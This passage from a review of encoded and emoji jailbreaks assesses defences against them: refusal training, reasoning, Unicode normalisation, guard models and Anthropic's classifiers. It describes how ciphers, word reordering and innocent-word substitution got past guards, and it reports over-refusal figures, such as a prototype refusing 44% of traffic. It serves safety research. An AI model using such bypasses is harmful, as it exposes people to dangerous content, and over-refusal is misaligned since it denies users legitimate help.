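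In a separate experiment, Coalson and Hong tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with a different defence that had not helped against reordered words. The attack reduced activity along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity cut the attack's success rate from 82% to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80%. The model could still refuse, but the reordered request did not activate its refusal mechanism. Mohan Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they copied activations from plain requests into coded ones, and here the random vector rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have worked.

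Coalson and Hong also tested Base64, ROT13 and text without vowels, but there was little room for improvement. The untrained models gave harmful answers to an average of 1.3% of these requests, and the trained models to 0.1%. No untrained model answered more than 1.5% of the Base64 requests harmfully, and ROT13 never succeeded. The models may have been unable to read these encodings. Zhang and colleagues found that none of their four models of similar size could read Base64. Missing vowels are a slightly better test, since Llama 3 8B answered 9% of those requests harmfully before the training and none afterwards.

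Training increased over-refusal more than the headline figure suggests. Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, but this figure averages two quite different tests. After training, the models answered 97.5% of everyday requests and 79.6% of XSTest questions, down from 92.4% on XSTest before training. The change on XSTest varied by model. Gemma 2 9B fell from 100% to 76%, while Qwen2.5-14B rose from 94% to 96%. Each model's result is based on only 50 questions, and the training data included other XSTest questions, which may have made the test easier.

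Redundant refusal mechanisms may be independent of one another and still all depend on the model first recognising harm. If an emoji or a cipher prevents that recognition, every mechanism could fail at once. To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to test the method on an encoding that the model demonstrably reads, such as Mohan Li and colleagues' letter code after the model has had harmless training.

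### Reasoning about policy before answering

Another approach is to train a model to reason in writing about a request and the relevant safety policy before it answers. Chua and colleagues cite *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) as an example. This could help with encodings because the model restates an unusual request in ordinary words as it reasons. Once it has interpreted a string of emojis as "the user is asking how to bake a cake", it can apply what it learned about refusing plain requests.

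Mohan Li and colleagues' experiment with restated requests supports part of this idea. Writing out each coded request in plain English made unsafe answers much rarer, without any reasoning about policy. But reasoning alone was not enough in their tests of commercial models. With their default reasoning settings, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet still gave more unsafe answers to coded requests than to plain English ones.

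These results don't show how much training on a written policy contributes, since the two models differ in many other ways. Isolating its effect would require training two versions of the same model on the same requests, one to reason about the policy before answering and one to answer directly. Reasoning could also increase the risk for some inputs. A model that would otherwise have misread a difficult emoji request might work out its meaning and, if it still failed to refuse, give a harmful answer. Reasoning also makes every answer slower and more expensive, including answers to harmless requests.

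The other methods have had little testing on reasoning models. Coalson and Hong excluded these models for lack of benchmarks and attacks designed for them. They add that their method may not apply directly, because reasoning models may refuse through different mechanisms. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off.

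## Filters, text normalisation and safety testing in deployed systems

Developers can also protect a chat model without retraining it by placing other programs around it. Some normalise the input, which means they rewrite unusual text in a standard form. Others, called guard models, check text for harm. A filter that can't interpret a form of writing can miss harmful text written in it, just as a model can if its safety training never covered that form.

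### Replacing emojis with their names

The Unicode standard has its own normalisation rules, but they don't turn emojis into words. They exist because Unicode can represent some characters in more than one way. The é in "café" may be a single code point, or an "e" followed by a separate code point for the accent. The form called NFC merges such pairs, so that a program searching for "café" finds both versions. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, a guide from the organisation that maintains the standard, recommends NFC for general text and notes that normalisation leaves most characters unchanged. Emojis are among them:

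| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| None | I dropped the café's 🍰 💀 |
| NFC | I dropped the café's 🍰 💀 |
| Official emoji names | I dropped the café's shortcake skull |

NFKC, a more aggressive form of normalisation than NFC, also replaces variants such as the full-width letters ｃａｋｅ with ordinary ones. Because this loses information, the Unicode Consortium considers it most appropriate for restricted uses such as identifiers. Like NFC, it leaves the cake emoji and Cyrillic lookalike letters unchanged, and Base64 already consists of ordinary characters. Gopinadh and Hussain applied NFC to all their emoji prompts for compatibility with different models, and still got some unsafe answers.

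Turning emojis into words therefore requires a list of names. The Unicode Consortium publishes a short name for each emoji, such as "pencil" for ✏, but these names mostly describe the picture. In the example above, the skull is slang for finding something painfully funny, so replacing it with its name makes the sentence nonsensical. Replacing the emoji in "Lovely, the oven broke again 🙃" with "upside-down face" similarly loses the irony. The sequence 🎂➡️🗑️ becomes "birthday cake right arrow wastebasket", so the model still has to infer that somebody threw the cake away.

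Better names would not fully solve this. The Unicode Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that an emoji can have more than one meaning because the standard encodes emojis mainly by their appearance. Names also differ between languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Emoji Names and Keywords* tells translators to adjust the name of the Japanese symbol for a beginner if the symbol represents something else where they live. A normaliser would have to choose a language for every message, including those that mix two.

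Cui and colleagues' test, which replaced emojis with words, suggests the benefit would be large for GPT-4o and small for Gemini 1.5 Pro. This estimate is rough because official emoji names might fit the sentences less well than the test's words did, and because nobody in the test was trying to get around a normaliser.

A developer could avoid garbling ordinary messages by sending the normalised copy only to a guard model and the original to the chat model. The guard model would then check a different text from the one the chat model answers, which is a problem if the emojis mean something that their names don't convey.

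### Screening requests and answers

A guard model can screen the request, the answer or both. Screening the request can stop a harmful exchange before the chat model replies, but the guard has to recognise harm in whatever form the user chooses. The answer is often easier to judge. If a user asks for a cake recipe entirely in emojis, the reply will probably mention flour and eggs in plain words, so a guard that couldn't read the request can still identify the recipe. This advantage shrinks when the chat model also answers in emojis or another encoding.

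A guard weaker than the chat model may be unable to read some requests that the chat model can, which is why Wei and colleagues called for safety-capability parity. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, by Mohan Li and colleagues, may provide an example. They trained GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which has documented safety checks, and the training went ahead despite the encoded harmful examples. Before training, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on every encoded ability test, so a checker of similar ability would have been unable to read those examples.

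Checking a model's answers for harm is not fully reliable either. *Emoji Attack* (Wei, Liu and Erichson, 2025) found that inserted emojis can make models that judge text for harm less accurate.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, compared the two positions. They asked GPT-4o to decode 78 harmless passages, 100 harmful requests and 100 harmful answers, and added one defence at a time. The table shows the percentage of texts that came back exactly right, averaged over four simple ciphers. GPT-4o could not read one of the four, which lowers every figure.

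| Defence | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Filter for improbable text | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Llama Guard on the input | 48 | 41 | 48 |
| Llama Guard on the output | 49 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o reviews its own output | 48 | 6 | 2 |

Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, made almost no difference when it screened the enciphered input, but when it screened the decoded output, it blocked most of the harmful texts without blocking the harmless ones. The task favours output screening because decoding always produces plain text, but a model that answers an ordinary emoji request in words also produces plain text.

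The improbable-text filter blocks input to which a language model assigns a low probability. It stopped most texts in two of the ciphers, both harmless and harmful, but let Morse code through, so a text's improbability was evidently a poor guide to whether it was harmful.

### Refusing to decode and withholding harm

Maskey and colleagues designed the experiment to separate two kinds of safety. When a user asks a model only to decode a harmful request, a correct reply reveals the request without answering it, so they regard a refusal as over-refusal. When the enciphered text is a harmful answer, decoding it produces harmful text, which the model should withhold. A model that followed this distinction would decode harmful requests as readily as harmless passages, but would rarely decode harmful answers.

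None of the five models Maskey and colleagues tested did so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of the harmless texts exactly, 46% of the harmful requests and 51% of the harmful answers. So it withheld the requests, which the researchers consider safe to decode, slightly more often than the answers. GPT-4o treated the three kinds of text almost the same.

A lower score does not always mean that the model refused. Maskey and colleagues also measured how much of the correct wording appeared in each reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. For harmful requests in the Caesar cipher, Claude's score fell from 1.00 to 0.65, as it would if the model had refused about a third of them. GPT-4o's exact matches in the same cipher fell from 90% to 76%, but its wording score only fell from 0.98 to 0.95, so it must have decoded nearly all of the text, with small errors. Maskey and colleagues think that models sometimes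 alter a dangerous word on purpose, but an ordinary decoding error would look the same.

The harmful answers were also mostly short opening lines. GPT-4o's willingness to decode them doesn't show that it would have decoded detailed instructions.

By Maskey and colleagues' standard, Llama Guard is too strict as an output filter because it blocks decoded requests as well as decoded answers. They would prefer an input filter that warns the chat model instead of blocking the message, so the model can still decode the text but be careful in its response. Such a filter would have to understand the cipher about as well as the chat model does. They suggest training small models to learn decoding from the large one, but they did not try it.

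### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe guard models that Anthropic built for Claude. They had first tried to train harmful behaviour out of the chat model using successful attacks as examples, but found that the improvement did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to program code. They then turned to separate guards, which they could update without changing the chat model.

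The "constitution" lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. The published example permits explaining the chemistry of baking and forbids producing chemical weapons. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase these or rewrite them in the style of known attacks, and the guards are trained on the results. Sharma and colleagues mention ciphers only when describing their test set, although they say some of the test's alterations also occur in the training data.

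To catch coded messages without decoding them, the input guard is instructed to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message contains, and any conversation too garbled to understand. The output guard scores the answer after every token and stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of a set of automated attacks on its own and more than 95% with the guards, even though the attacks used methods absent from the guards' training. Input guards did worse on unfamiliar disguises than on familiar ones, though the gap was smaller for larger guards. Output guards did better on the unfamiliar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because a new disguise for a request doesn't necessarily make the answer look new, and because some disguises degraded the answers in ways that looked suspicious. Mismatched generalisation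 can evidently affect guards as well as chat models, and screening the answer is one way around it.

The guards used 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's post about the project, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had refused about 44% of traffic. The improved guards still wrongly flagged 26% of difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

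Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. One of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all eight. Ciphers and encodings that hid the answer from the output guard were among the most successful strategies, despite the rule against coded communication. Another was replacing sensitive words with innocent ones, which is similar to replacing a word with an emoji.

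### Reading the request and the answer together

Further tests exposed attacks that worked because one guard checked only the request and the other checked only the answer. Some answers could be understood only alongside the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input guard with one that checks the whole exchange as the answer appears. They needed no new training method, because the existing input guard already worked well in the new role.

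That guard cost more to run, so they put a linear probe in front of it. The probe is cheap because it reads activations that the chat model has to compute anyway. It scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the larger guard. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × guard

If the probe gives 2 and the guard gives −1, the final score is 0.65. During training, the probe's score is averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd token cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged. This should also help with emojis, whose byte fragments could otherwise produce isolated spikes in the score.

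A small external guard may be unable to decode an encoded message, but a probe can draw on whatever the chat model has decoded. The probe still has to recognise harm in the model's representation of the text, and Mohan Li and colleagues' probes, trained on plain text, became much less accurate on their letter code. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on disguised text as well as plain text, which may reduce the problem, but they report no separate results for ciphers or emojis.

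Researchers paid people to attack each version of the system and counted the serious weaknesses, meaning attack methods that got it to answer more than five of the eight forbidden questions in reasonable detail.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
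| Small guard, then large guard | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute than the original. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the chat model. The gain in safety is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. If the final system were no safer per attempt than the original, they would still find at most one weakness about 15% of the time. The forbidden questions and the rewards also changed during the project.

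Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, comparing it with the 0.38-point increase measured in 2025. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

These guards also cover only a narrow range of harm. The ones that attackers tested cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and those in the automated tests of 2025 cover only chemical weapons. The chat model's own refusals or some other filter would have to stop a request for help with fraud, whether it was written in emojis or plain English.

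### The cost of blocking unusual text

Blocking every message that contains emojis would stop emoji attacks, but it would also block many ordinary messages. Suppose a service receives a million messages with emojis a day, ten of which are disguised harmful requests. A blanket block would stop 999,990 harmless messages, while a guard that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages would block about 1,000 of them and catch at most ten harmful ones.

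Ciphers are rarer in everyday use, so blocking them outright affects fewer harmless requests, but Sharma and colleagues' rule could still stop a child who writes a cake recipe in a secret alphabet, or someone who wants to teach the model words from a small language. Under this rule, a cipher is reason enough to block a request, whereas Maskey and colleagues want the model to decode the text and judge the result. Blocking a few harmless puzzles may be justified to protect information about weapons of mass destruction, but the same rule would be harder to justify for milder harms.

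If a filter is more likely to block unusual text, users who write in poorly covered languages could receive many of its mistaken refusals, and an average refusal rate can hide this. If one language made up 0.1% of a service's traffic, and the filter blocked half of the messages in that language and nothing else, the overall refusal rate would be 0.05%, the same as that of Anthropic's final system. There is no sign that Anthropic's refusals are distributed in this way, but the overall rate alone cannot rule it out. Developers would need to publish refusal rates for each language, and for harmless messages with and without emojis.

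### Reporting safety and ability together

Published safety tests often pool results for different kinds of input. Sharma and colleagues included ciphers, translations and rewordings in their automated attacks, and converted encoded answers back into plain English before grading them. But their main result is a single success rate for all the attacks. Anthropic also had outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, attack versions of its guards. The pooled results in Anthropic's two papers don't show how encoded requests compared with translated ones.

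Developers could instead report ability and safety scores side by side for each form, as Mohan Li and colleagues did for their letter code. The two scores are not on a common scale, so the important measure is how much each changes between forms. The invented results below, for four systems, show why a safety score alone is not enough. Each system receives 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests in plain words, and again with emojis.

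| System | Harmless answered, plain | Harmless answered, emojis | Harmful answered unsafely, plain | Harmful answered unsafely, emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read the emojis | 95 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Blocks all emojis | 95 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads them and refuses harm | 95 | 92 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads them but seldom refuses | 95 | 92 | 1 | 40 |

Systems that can't read emojis or that block every emoji look slightly safer than the one that works properly if you compare only the last column. The difference shows up in the results for harmless requests, which should resemble the harmful ones in subject and length, as Mohan Li and colleagues' harmless twins did.

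Cunningham and colleagues measured how disguise affects a model's ability, using two attacks that had got past the older guards. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of GPQA questions correctly in normal use, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. The second attack is less useful to an attacker because it reduces the model's score by more than half, though the researchers warn that others could probably find disguises that reduce it less. These figures would be more informative alongside the rate of unsafe answers under each attack.

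Testers of a deployed system also need to run every form of a request with the filters on and with them off. Doing both would have helped to explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's empty replies to coded requests. Results with the filters on show the risk to the public, and results with them off show what would happen if someone bypassed the filters or another company used the same model without them.
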